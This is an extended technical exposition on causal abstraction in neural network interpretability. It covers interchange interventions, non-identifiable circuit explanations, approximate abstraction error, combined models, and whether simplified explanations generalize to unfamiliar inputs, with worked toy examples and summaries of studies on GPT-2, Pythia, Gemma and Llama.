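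Control tasks show how well a map can perform when the network does not contain the variable being tested. Sutter and colleagues trained a map so that the carried 1 changed Llama's answers by 10, then trained the same kind of map to change them by every other whole number from 1 to 9. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for each number. No sensible method of addition makes the total 3 larger because the ones digits carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries in the proposed way. A control task cannot show that a particular match is false, but if a map succeeds at tasks that there is no reason to expect the network to support, its success at a plausible task is not enough to show that the network works that way.

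## Whether one network can match several algorithms

Even without a contrived map or a parasite feature, two different algorithms can match the same network, and sometimes both matches are correct. Suppose a network adds three numbers in two layers. The first layer holds S = x + y and copies of y and z. The second layer holds

U = S − y

T = y + z

and the output is U + T. For the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), the program that adds x and y first predicts 14, and the one that adds y and z first predicts 12. Swapping S in the first layer makes U equal to 6 and leaves T at 8, so the network outputs 14. Swapping T in the second layer gives 1 + 11, which is 12. Both programs match the network on every pair of inputs.

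This is harmless, because a fuller account with S, U and T contains both programs, and their predictions about changes to the network never conflict. The sentence "it outputs the sum" is a coarser version of either program and is consistent with both.

### Two accounts that contradict each other

A different network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1:

p = A OR B

q = A OR B

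r = 1 − A − B

output = 1 if p + q + r is at least 2, otherwise 0

An obvious algorithm for this task has two inner variables:

E = A OR B

N = NOT (A AND B)

output = E AND N

A researcher could locate E in p and N in r, since r is −1 only when both inputs are 1. Swapping p alone or r alone then gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. But a second researcher could locate E in q instead and get the same perfect scores. Each account treats the unit that the other uses for E as irrelevant.

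On the input (1, 0), p and q are 1 and r is 0. Setting q to 0 lowers the total from 2 to 1 and changes the answer to 0, but the account that locates E in p predicts no change. Setting p to 0 refutes the other account in the same way. Having two accounts like these is harmful because anyone who relies on either one will make wrong predictions about some interventions.

Swapping both variables at once can make the network's answer differ from the algorithm's. If E and N both take their values from the source (1, 0) while the base is (0, 0), the algorithm predicts 1. In the network, p becomes 1 and r becomes 0, but q stays at 0, so the total is 1 and the answer is 0. Constructive abstraction requires the answers to match under joint changes like this one, so neither account meets the full definition.

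### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Most of these networks had two inputs and learned one logical operation, such as XOR. The researchers call two explanations incompatible if they address the same question by the same method but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If a method's criteria accept incompatible explanations, its explanations are non-identifiable, a term from statistics.

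They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still get every answer right when everything else is removed. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in each circuit, in every way that fits the activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula and looked for neurons that match its inner variables with an IIA of 100%.

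In one XOR network with two inner layers of three neurons, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network. As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations.

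These totals include many explanations that are not real rivals. When Méloux and colleagues applied the algorithm-first approach to another XOR network, four of the 56 formulas equivalent to XOR passed, in 12 placements. One of the four is "A or B, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which value of a neuron counts as true.

Other entries in the list do conflict. The formula "A or B, and not both" passes with "A or B" in either of two neurons, just like p and q. Méloux and colleagues swapped one variable at a time, but their results imply that neither placement would pass a joint swap. This is because the joint swap for one placement produces the same activations as a single swap for the other, yet the two predictions differ.

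Some of the circuit interpretations conflict in another way. Two interpretations of one circuit differ only in the operation at the output neuron, and only when both neurons feeding it are 0. No input produces that combination, but a researcher could set both neurons to 0 to see which interpretation is right. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that common tests leave a lot undecided, but weaker evidence that a network has thousands of different algorithms that no intervention could tell apart.

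Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to toy ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that implement identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. These structural differences look harmless. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits obtained through different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

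### Tests that disagree about the same explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced an alternative to interchange interventions that tests an explanation causally by intervening only on the network. The test works back from the output and replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that gives the corresponding part of the explanation the same value. For parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, making all these replacements together should not change the network's performance.

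Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A broad account of the transformer's final steps preserved 88% of its performance when combined with a more detailed claim about one part, and 84% when combined with a more detailed claim about another. With both claims, the account preserved 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements, so the test is harder for them to pass. An explanation in which every detail matters permits no replacements that change anything, so it passes automatically.

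A third test, local consistency, comes from *Research agenda*, an essay about describing a computation while leaving out irrelevant details. It requires a map that reads each of the explanation's variables from the network, and compares the two one step at a time:

reading after the network's next step = explanation's next step after reading

In its simplest form, the test uses only activations from ordinary runs. An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction passes both this test and the interchange test. Otherwise, each of the three tests accepts some explanations that another rejects.

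For example, suppose a network adds x, y and z in both orders and averages the results:

output = ½(S + z) + ½(x + T)

The proposed explanation includes only S = x + y and output = S + z. It satisfies local consistency because S + z equals the network's output in every ordinary run, but it fails under an interchange intervention. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), the explanation predicts 14, but the network averages 14 with the 9 from its other route and outputs 11.5.

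Causal scrubbing keeps S and z but takes x and T from a random input, because the explanation leaves out that route. If the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the output is then typically off by about 3.5, and the explanation fails. This result depends on measuring the average size of the error. Causal scrubbing compares averages over many runs, and the average output would stay the same because the positive and negative errors cancel out.

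The table adds two explanations that get different verdicts.

| Network | Proposed explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages two ways of adding | Mentions only one way | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| h = x + y, output = max(0, −h), with positive inputs | h holds x − y, and the output is always 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
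| S = x + y, output = S + z | S = x + y, output = S − z | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In the second row, no swap of h changes the output, so tests that check only outputs cannot detect the invented variable. Local consistency detects it because the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same h but different values of x − y. In the third row, causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose replacements and never calculates the output that the explanation predicts. An ordinary comparison of outputs would catch that mistake.

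Using all three tests would reject more false explanations, but also some that are good enough for a particular purpose. For example, an explanation that describes only one of the averaging network's two routes may be enough for someone who only wants a correct derivation of its ordinary answers, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know about both.

### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

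In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use a similar averaging construction in a proof. Given any two circuits with the same behaviour, they build a third that runs both and averages the results, and show that both originals are abstractions of it. They count only interventions on inputs and outputs, so the proof doesn't conflict with the failed swap of S. They conclude that researchers can compare interpretations meaningfully only at a fixed level of detail.

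They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work the same way before knowing how either one works.

The method, called Congruity, creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one variant's activations into another's. Let a be the share of trials in which a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the first as to a variant of the second, and let b be the corresponding share for the second network. The score is

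Congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|

If variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, a and b are both about ½ and the score is about 1. If variants are always closest to other variants of the same network, a and b are both 1 and the score is 0. A high score doesn't prove that the variants are indistinguishable, because a = 1 and b = 0 also gives 1. That could happen if the first network's variants were all alike and the second's were scattered around them.

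Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same program had high scores, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one duplicate-finding program averaged 0.01.

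They also compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The scores fit this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study the 160-million-weight Pythia to learn how the 2.8-billion-weight one does this task. But two pairings of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

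They also define interpretive compression, which measures how much an interpretation leaves open about the network:

interpretive compression = largest distance between any two circuits that implement the interpretation

The distance here is between the circuits' activations. If an interpretation copies a circuit in full detail and only one map is permitted, it has a single implementation, so its interpretive compression is 0. With unrestricted maps, the interpretation "it outputs the right answer" fits every circuit that does the task, so its interpretive compression is as large as possible. Unlike description length, interpretive compression measures the variety of networks that fit an interpretation.

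Sun and Toneva prove that the difference between two interpretations is at most the sum of their interpretive compressions, the difference between the networks' activations, and some error terms. Similar activations are therefore good evidence of a shared interpretation only if both interpretive compressions are small. The method also doesn't help researchers choose between two accounts of a single network. To make the variants, they must already know which parts are irrelevant, and the accounts that locate E in p or q differ on which parts those are.

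### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues found that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. They think researchers expect this partly because people prefer a single coherent story. Physicists, though, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

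One response is to ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues see this response in the dispute over the "interpretability illusion", where Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found with DAS are useful for both. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they help people intervene, because they identify which parts to change.

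This is a good reason to accept both programs that match the same adder at different layers, but not both accounts of the XOR network, because those make different predictions about setting q to 0. Contradictory accounts can be equally useful only if nobody needs the interventions for which their predictions differ. That may be true for a researcher studying ordinary inputs, but an auditor checking whether disabling one unit will remove a behaviour needs to know whether another unit does the same job.

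Another response is to prefer the shortest model that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node. In their experiments, simplicity did not identify a single explanation. It also fails to do so in the XOR network, where the accounts that locate E in p and in q are equally long. Both are shorter than the correct account, which has to mention all three units, so preferring the shortest model would favour a false explanation over the true one.

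If trivial models are allowed, choosing the shortest one means choosing a model that contains only the answer. Length is more useful after stricter tests have removed the contradictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers give a causal justification for every part they leave out, which would rule out both accounts of the XOR network. Among the compatible accounts that remain, such as the two adding programs and the fuller model that contains them, a shorter one is often easier to use, but the choice depends on whether someone wants to change S, T or both.

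## How much an approximate match explains

Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so there may be no exactly matching accounts to choose among. The best model of how Alpaca compares prices scored 90%, and the best rotation for a city's country in Llama scored 64%. How much such an approximate match explains depends on how large the failures are and where they occur.

### Ways to measure the error

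Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended the exact definition to models that are slightly wrong. In an exact abstraction, such as the election model, running an intervention and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first. Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the two results and take the worst case:

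error = largest distance between the two results, over all inputs and all allowed interventions

If the error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. Setting α to 0 gives the exact definition.

The distance measure has to be chosen. A researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender can give gender a weight of 0, and a colleague can do the reverse. The same model may then be an exact match by one measure and a poor match by the other.

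Judging a model by its worst case can also be too strict. Setting a room's temperature to 70°F normally warms the whole room, but superheating one corner and freezing the rest could give the same average. It would be odd to reject a model of heating because it fails in a case that no ordinary heater produces. Beckers and colleagues therefore define versions of the error measure that average over inputs and over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each one is. These versions still use the largest average error across high-level interventions. Another version gives the probability that the error reaches a certain size, for people who mind only large mistakes.

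IIA averages over the interventions too, and it counts each result as simply right or wrong. Two faulty adders show how much this matters. Both store S = x + y, and the proposed explanation of both is output = S + z. The first adder outputs 0 whenever S is 20 and is otherwise correct. The second always outputs 1 too much. With random whole numbers from 1 to 10, swapping S between inputs gives these results:

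| Measure | Outputs 0 when S is 20 | Always 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 30 | 1 |
| Average error for the worst value of S | 25.5 | 1 |
| Average error over all swaps | 0.255 | 1 |
| IIA | 99% | 0% |

The explanation fits the second adder better by the first two measures and the first adder better by the other two. Judged by its IIA of 0%, the explanation seems worthless for the second adder, although adding 1 to its formula would make it exact. Causal abstraction error can take the size of each mistake into account. Méloux and colleagues point out that the inner variables can contain errors even when IIA is perfect.

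Asiaee's bound on the IIA of pruned networks assumed that the top answer always leads by some minimum. A more general version allows for close calls. If pruning changes no logit by more than ε, the leading answer can fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε is safe. It follows that

share of changed answers ≤ share of swaps with a lead of 2ε or less + share of swaps with a logit error above ε

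For example, if the lead is 2 or less in 3% of swaps and some logit is off by more than 1 in 2% of them, IIA is at least 95%.

An average also depends on which swaps go into it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) pruned a network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping the 256 units of one layer that varied most. IIA was 99% when each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Only 64 of the milder swaps were enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the first score was above 90%. But no number of them would have revealed the second score, so Asiaee recommends reporting results for several strengths of intervention.

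### What an average hides

Suppose a high-level model fails on every pair that includes any of a particular 0.5% of inputs, and succeeds on all other pairs. A random base and source both avoid those inputs with probability 0.995 × 0.995, so IIA is still about 99%, even though the model is always wrong for anyone who needs to understand one of those inputs.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found a similar problem in the circuit previously traced for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It compared the circuit's output with the whole model's in the worst cases instead of on average. The two differed most when the object being given was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Such objects may appear in only a few of the test sentences, so the average agreement can stay high.

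Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or that it could be completely misleading, and either is possible. If the failures all involve certain inputs, as in the example above, a score of 70% means that the explanation is perfect for about 84% of inputs, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. If the failures are scattered evenly over all the pairs, there may be no sizeable group of inputs for which it is reliable. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at which pairs fail.

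Asiaee's method lets researchers test suspicious interventions more often without distorting the average, because they give each of those results less weight. In the pruned digit network, the method roughly doubled the number of swaps needed to confirm a good match, but Asiaee found it more useful for detecting failures.

### How failures can reveal a missing variable

Li and colleagues use the pattern of failures to improve an explanation. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", in which A, B and C are each true half the time. Their first hypothesis was deliberately crude, and its only variable was the final answer. As expected, DAS located this variable almost perfectly just before the output. It also found an earlier site, in layer 7, where the hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%.

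A feature that holds only C would get nearly the same score. Swapping it combines the source's C with the base's "A and B", whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. If C is true in the source, which happens half the time, both results are true. If C is false, the network gives the base's value of "A and B" and the hypothesis predicts the source's value. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so the two values agree with probability

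0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

The expected IIA is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125

So a feature that ignores two of the three inputs can score 81% when researchers test it as if it were the whole answer.

To find out what was missing, Li and colleagues drew a graph with a point for each input. A line joins two points if swaps between those inputs work in both directions. If the feature holds only C, a line joins every pair of inputs with the same value of "A and B", but inputs with different values are joined only if C is true in both. The graph therefore has two dense groups with relatively few lines between them.

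Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph is hard, so the researchers used an approximate search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. The missing variable was "A and B", which was always false in one of the groups they found and always true in the other. The first group is more informative because the answer there equals C, so many of the swaps should change it. In the second group the answer is always true, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed.

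Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis and repeated the procedure at an earlier place where it matched only partly. This produced a group in which A was always false. That is weak evidence by itself, because "A and B" is then always false too, so swaps within the group should change nothing. But a separate search also located A there. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". A direct test for the variable "A or C" would strengthen this conclusion, since one network can match several algorithms.

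The method also depended on someone recognising what the groups had in common. Here the researchers knew the formula and could label every input with A, B and C. In an unfamiliar task they might find two clean groups and still not know which variable separates them.

### Lists of names and languages of cities

The second test used a small version of Google's Gemma 2. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of pairs worked in both directions. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements.

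Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this by comparing scores for each position. They propose two further mechanisms. In the lexical one, the model stores the word in the question, such as "cup", and looks for the statement that contains it. In the reflexive one, it stores a pointer to the answer itself, such as "John". Suppose John fills the cup in the source's fourth statement, but the base has the cup in its seventh statement and John in its ninth. After a swap, the positional mechanism gives the name in the base's fourth statement, the lexical one gives the name in the seventh, and the reflexive one gives John. If John did not appear in the base, the reflexive mechanism would fail.

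Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. A rule that accepts the first three positions and the last picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier based on features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%, but its rule is harder to read.

The third test looked at how Llama represents the language spoken in a city. The researchers used a version of DAS that is also designed to leave a city's other attributes, such as its continent and time zone, unchanged. IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. The graph showed one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while IIA for the remaining cities was very low.

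The 98% is much less impressive than it sounds, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so any harmless swap would succeed. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the method had isolated the language variable only by losing most of what distinguishes one language from another. The graph helped show why the hypothesis failed, but it did not identify inputs for which the language variable had been found.

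### Different models for different inputs

If an explanation works for only some inputs, researchers can use another for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues do this with combined causal models, which divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own model. For three-number addition, a combined model could say:

- if x is 3 or less, add x and y first;
- if x is 4, 5 or 6, add y and z first;
- if x is 7 or more, use the trivial model, which only says that the output is the sum.

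When an explanation assigns different inputs to different models, its strength is defined as the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one. In this example, strength is 60%. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives zero strength but perfect faithfulness, measured here by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Full strength is possible by assigning every input to "add x and y first", but the explanation may then be less faithful.

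To build a combined model, the researchers first set a minimum IIA. For each candidate model, an algorithm looks for the largest group of inputs that meets this minimum, starting with the inputs on which the most swaps succeed. It assigns the largest of these groups to its model and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

In layer 7 of the GPT-2 small that adds three numbers, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. One combination used y alone for some inputs and x + y for others. This fits the earlier finding that the network moves gradually from separate numbers to their sum.

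The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on 64 logical expressions, such as "NOT (NOT X AND Y)". In layer 10, single models with perfect faithfulness covered at most half of the inputs. Some combinations of two models covered 75%, and one combination covered 88%.

A location that had nothing to do with the answer could do almost as well. Swaps there would never change the network's answer. In half of the inputs, X is true after applying any NOT directly in front of it. Within this group, a model whose variable is that value of X also predicts no change, so every swap succeeds. From the other half, the expressions with a NOT in front of X can be assigned to a model whose variable is that NOT. Every swap within this second group also succeeds, and the two models together cover 75% of the inputs.

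The scores of 50% and 75% are therefore not evidence that layer 10 held these variables, though the 88% is somewhat better evidence. The addition results are less vulnerable to this problem because far fewer inputs share any one value. The most common value of x + y, 11, accounts for only a tenth of the inputs. Researchers could largely avoid the problem by also reporting the score on swaps that should change the answer.

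### When adding cases produces a lookup table

A combined model can become more faithful simply because its groups are smaller. The algorithm tests each model only on pairs within its own group, so with ten groups of equal size, 90% of all pairs go untested. If every input had its own group, no swaps between different inputs would remain, and the score would be perfect whatever the models were.

Listing the groups also takes space. For the 64 logical expressions, a combination of two models leaves three options for each input, counting the trivial model. Recording which option applies takes up to 64 × log₂3, or about 101 bits, compared with 64 bits for a table of the network's answers. The list may still be worth having, because it gives some information about the network's inner variables, which the table does not. But if someone has to look up each input to find out how the network processes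 it, they have learned little that applies to any other input.

A rule such as "use this model when x is 3 or less" takes a few bits to state, and researchers can test it on inputs that weren't used to choose it. The positional rule for Gemma passes this kind of test fairly well. The algorithm for combining models returns lists of inputs instead, so researchers would still have to find a rule behind each list. If no short rule predicts which inputs are on each list, the combined model is mostly a record of which swaps succeeded.

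Splitting the inputs is most convincing when the network does something different in each group. If x determined which order of addition the network used, a researcher could look for the part that selects the order and change that part. Without such a part, the boundary between the groups may only mark where two inaccurate models happen to fail.

### Whether a network can make a mistake

More cases can always make an explanation fit better, but sometimes the better fit seems to miss the point. Suppose a network compares two pairs of objects of 100 kinds. It works perfectly, except that it treats a violin and a viola in the second pair as the same. One explanation, M, uses the variable

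B₂ = 1 if the second pair is the same, otherwise 0

Another, M*, builds in the exception:

B₂* = 1 if the second pair is the same or consists of a violin and a viola, otherwise 0

If all kinds are equally common, M has an IIA of 99.98% and M* has 100%.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a case like this to raise a problem about representation. Many philosophers hold that a part of a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. According to M, the network wrongly registers the violin and the viola as the same, which explains why its final answer is wrong. According to M*, the variable has the value it should have, and every later step also works properly. So the more accurate model does not allow for an inner mistake. But the network strictly implements M* under the definition of implementation that Geiger, Harding and Icard defend.

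A supporter of M* can still say that the final answer is wrong, because the task determines the right answer, but cannot use M* to say that the second comparison went wrong while the final one worked. M* is also more useful to anyone who needs to know how the network handles violins and violas.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give two possible reasons for preferring M. If the network belongs to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, M describes what the network is moving towards. M is also simpler, and people who habitually look for simple algorithms may make better predictions.

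The second reason alone does not seem to be enough. The ideal gas law is simple and useful, but nobody thinks a gas makes a mistake when it departs from the law. Calling a departure a mistake also requires a standard for what the system is supposed to do. A gas has no such standard, but correction or further training can supply one for a neural network.

Interventions cannot distinguish between the two descriptions of the error. If a researcher replaces the network's result for the violin and viola with its result for a violin and a drum, the final answer becomes correct. M and M* both predict this, because both variables change to 0. Description length cannot distinguish between them either. Specifying one of the 4,950 possible pairs of different kinds takes 13 bits, and the total length is the same whether those bits are part of the model or part of a list of its errors.

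Some mismatches are better evidence of a different algorithm than of a mistake. Suppose an engineer disables the unit h₄ in the hand-made equality network. The network then treats the second pair as the same when it is (0, 1), and the equality algorithm's IIA falls to 75%. But another rule fits perfectly:

B₂ = 1 if A₃ is not greater than A₄, otherwise 0

This rule is as short as the equality algorithm, so simplicity is no reason to keep that algorithm and count a quarter of the swaps as errors. The network still gets some answers wrong on the task, but it is best described as checking for the wrong relation.

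Studies of trained networks often exclude the inputs that would help most with this question. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only inputs that the network answered correctly, to avoid confusing a bad explanation with poor performance. The Alpaca study's results on wrong answers are some evidence that a network can follow an algorithm and still make a mistake, though researchers would need to find the failing step to confirm this.

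## Whether a match must also predict new behaviour and be short enough to grasp

Every network is a perfect high-level model of itself. If a researcher treats each activation as its own high-level variable, every intervention has the same effect in both models, because they are the same model. IIA is 100%, and nobody has to search for an alignment map. But offering GPT-2 small as an explanation of GPT-2 small explains nothing new. It is also too long to grasp, since reading out its 124 million weights at one per second would take almost four years.

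A causal match is therefore not enough for a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point in *Evaluating Explanations* about the complete record of a network's calculations on a given input. This record traces every causal step from input to output and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. But they don't count it as a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and treats every input separately. They add that without a demand for simplicity, the point of a highly complex abstraction is unclear.

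The copy fails as an explanation only because it is too large to grasp. It gives the same answer as the network on any new input, and the same further training changes both in the same way. A short algorithm can match a network's steps on the inputs that researchers tested but go wrong on others. Brevity and correct prediction are therefore separate requirements, and a causal match doesn't guarantee either.

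### Why an explanation should cover new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation doesn't require a match to predict new behaviour or be short enough to grasp. They find it hard to imagine what more than a causal match anyone could want when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one moment. One advantage of their definition is that whether a network implements an algorithm doesn't depend on who is asking.

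But they think people almost never want so little, for three reasons. People see only a small sample of what a system does, and want a manageable description of what it would do elsewhere. People may also want to know how it will behave after further training. Finally, most tasks are open-ended. Nobody can list every input that counts as "summarising a text", so an explanation of why a model summarises well has to cover texts nobody has tried.

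They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. Perhaps the child compares the shapes, compares the facial expressions, and then compares the two results. If so, and if the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with two shapes and two arrows, since the steps are the same. If the child fails, the explanation was too broad, and whatever the child used to compare the faces represents sameness at most within a limited domain.

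We can run the same test on the hand-made equality network by letting its inputs be 2 as well as 0 or 1. The network still gets all 81 combinations right, and the algorithm that compares each pair predicts every answer. The running-parity program predicts the network's answer for only 41 of the 65 inputs that contain a 2. For the input (2, 2, 2, 2), for example, it predicts "different" because its inner variables are always 0 or 1 and so never equal 2, while the network correctly answers "same". A contrived map could make this program match perfectly on zeros and ones, but its errors on the new inputs show that it fails as a general account of the network, and we need no rule about which maps to allow to see this.

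Prediction can't replace the causal test, though. A model consisting only of the description "it compares the relations" also predicts correctly on all 65 new inputs, but doesn't specify the steps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also explain why the choice of map should matter for prediction. An algorithm carries over to arrows only if the network turns a pair of arrows into the right value of the variable for the second pair. This is plausible if the network itself uses the variable, but there is little reason to expect it if the variable exists only because of a contrived map. They suggest that this may partly justify linear maps, but expect the best restriction on maps to vary between kinds of system and task.

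Further training is a harder case, because two networks can implement the same algorithm and learn differently. Take the adder with two activations, and a second version in which h₁ is ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller. Both add perfectly, and an alignment map only has to divide by ten to find the same variables in the second. Now train only the output weights for one step, to make the answer for (1, 2, 3) 7 instead of 6. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its activation:

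change in weight = learning rate × error × activation

On (1, 2, 3), h₁ and h₂ are −0.6 and 4.2 in the first adder, and −6 and 4.2 in the second. On (4, 5, 6), they are 0.6 and 10.8 in the first, and 6 and 10.8 in the second. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first adder's answer for (1, 2, 3) rises by 0.01 × (0.36 + 17.64) = 0.18, and the second's by 0.01 × (36 + 17.64) = 0.54. The same weight changes also affect the answers for (4, 5, 6):

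| Input | Before | First adder after one step | Second adder after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6.18 | 6.54 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 15.45 | 15.09 |

The program that adds x and y, then adds z, matched both networks equally well, so it could not have predicted this difference. Predicting the effects of training also requires knowing the scale of the activations and the training rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such explanations must take account of how a system learns. They cite evidence about new inputs, but no experiment that uses an algorithm to predict the effects of further training.

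### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about short descriptions in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks learned to predict almost perfectly which bracket closes next, even in arrangements they had never seen, and got about 75% right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

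The researchers then simplified the attention step that finds the bracket to be closed, in one case by keeping only the few directions along which its activations varied most. With four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original almost every time on familiar arrangements, but much less often on unfamiliar ones. Even with eight, it failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. It probably failed because the main directions recorded coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These were enough for the easier cases, but the original network also relied on finer differences.

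Another simplification put all the attention on a single bracket instead of spreading it out. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the network. A simplified model can therefore make a network seem better or worse than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks that predict the next character of computer code. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one part that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

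These experiments are good evidence against trusting a compression just because it works on familiar data. They are less direct evidence about causal abstraction, because the researchers compared attention patterns and predictions but did not swap high-level variables between inputs. The networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions from more varied data might narrow the gap.

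### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) later tested, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, whether causal variables help predict if an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model's answers to unfamiliar inputs are correct. They used five tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, the price-range questions, factual recall, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and an instruction-following task. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used DAS to find its variables on ordinary inputs. Then they changed details that should not matter, such as the currency or the wording.

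Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variable in a usable form. In the Mary and John task, the variable records whether the answer is the first name or the second. To test a sentence with unfamiliar names, the researchers copy the variable from that sentence into several ordinary sentences that the model completed correctly. If the model then picks the name in the matching position each time, they predict that its answer to the unfamiliar sentence was right.

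They compared this with two common methods. One measures confidence by the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last word of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often each method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. For the confidence method, it shows the best of four versions.

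| Task and change | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Mary and John, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 77% | 61% | over 99% |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 77% | 69% | 81% |
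| Following an instruction, greater length | 97% → 96% | 93% | 83% | 86% |

The causal variables mattered most when conditions changed. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where the best causal and non-causal methods were within seven points of each other on every task.

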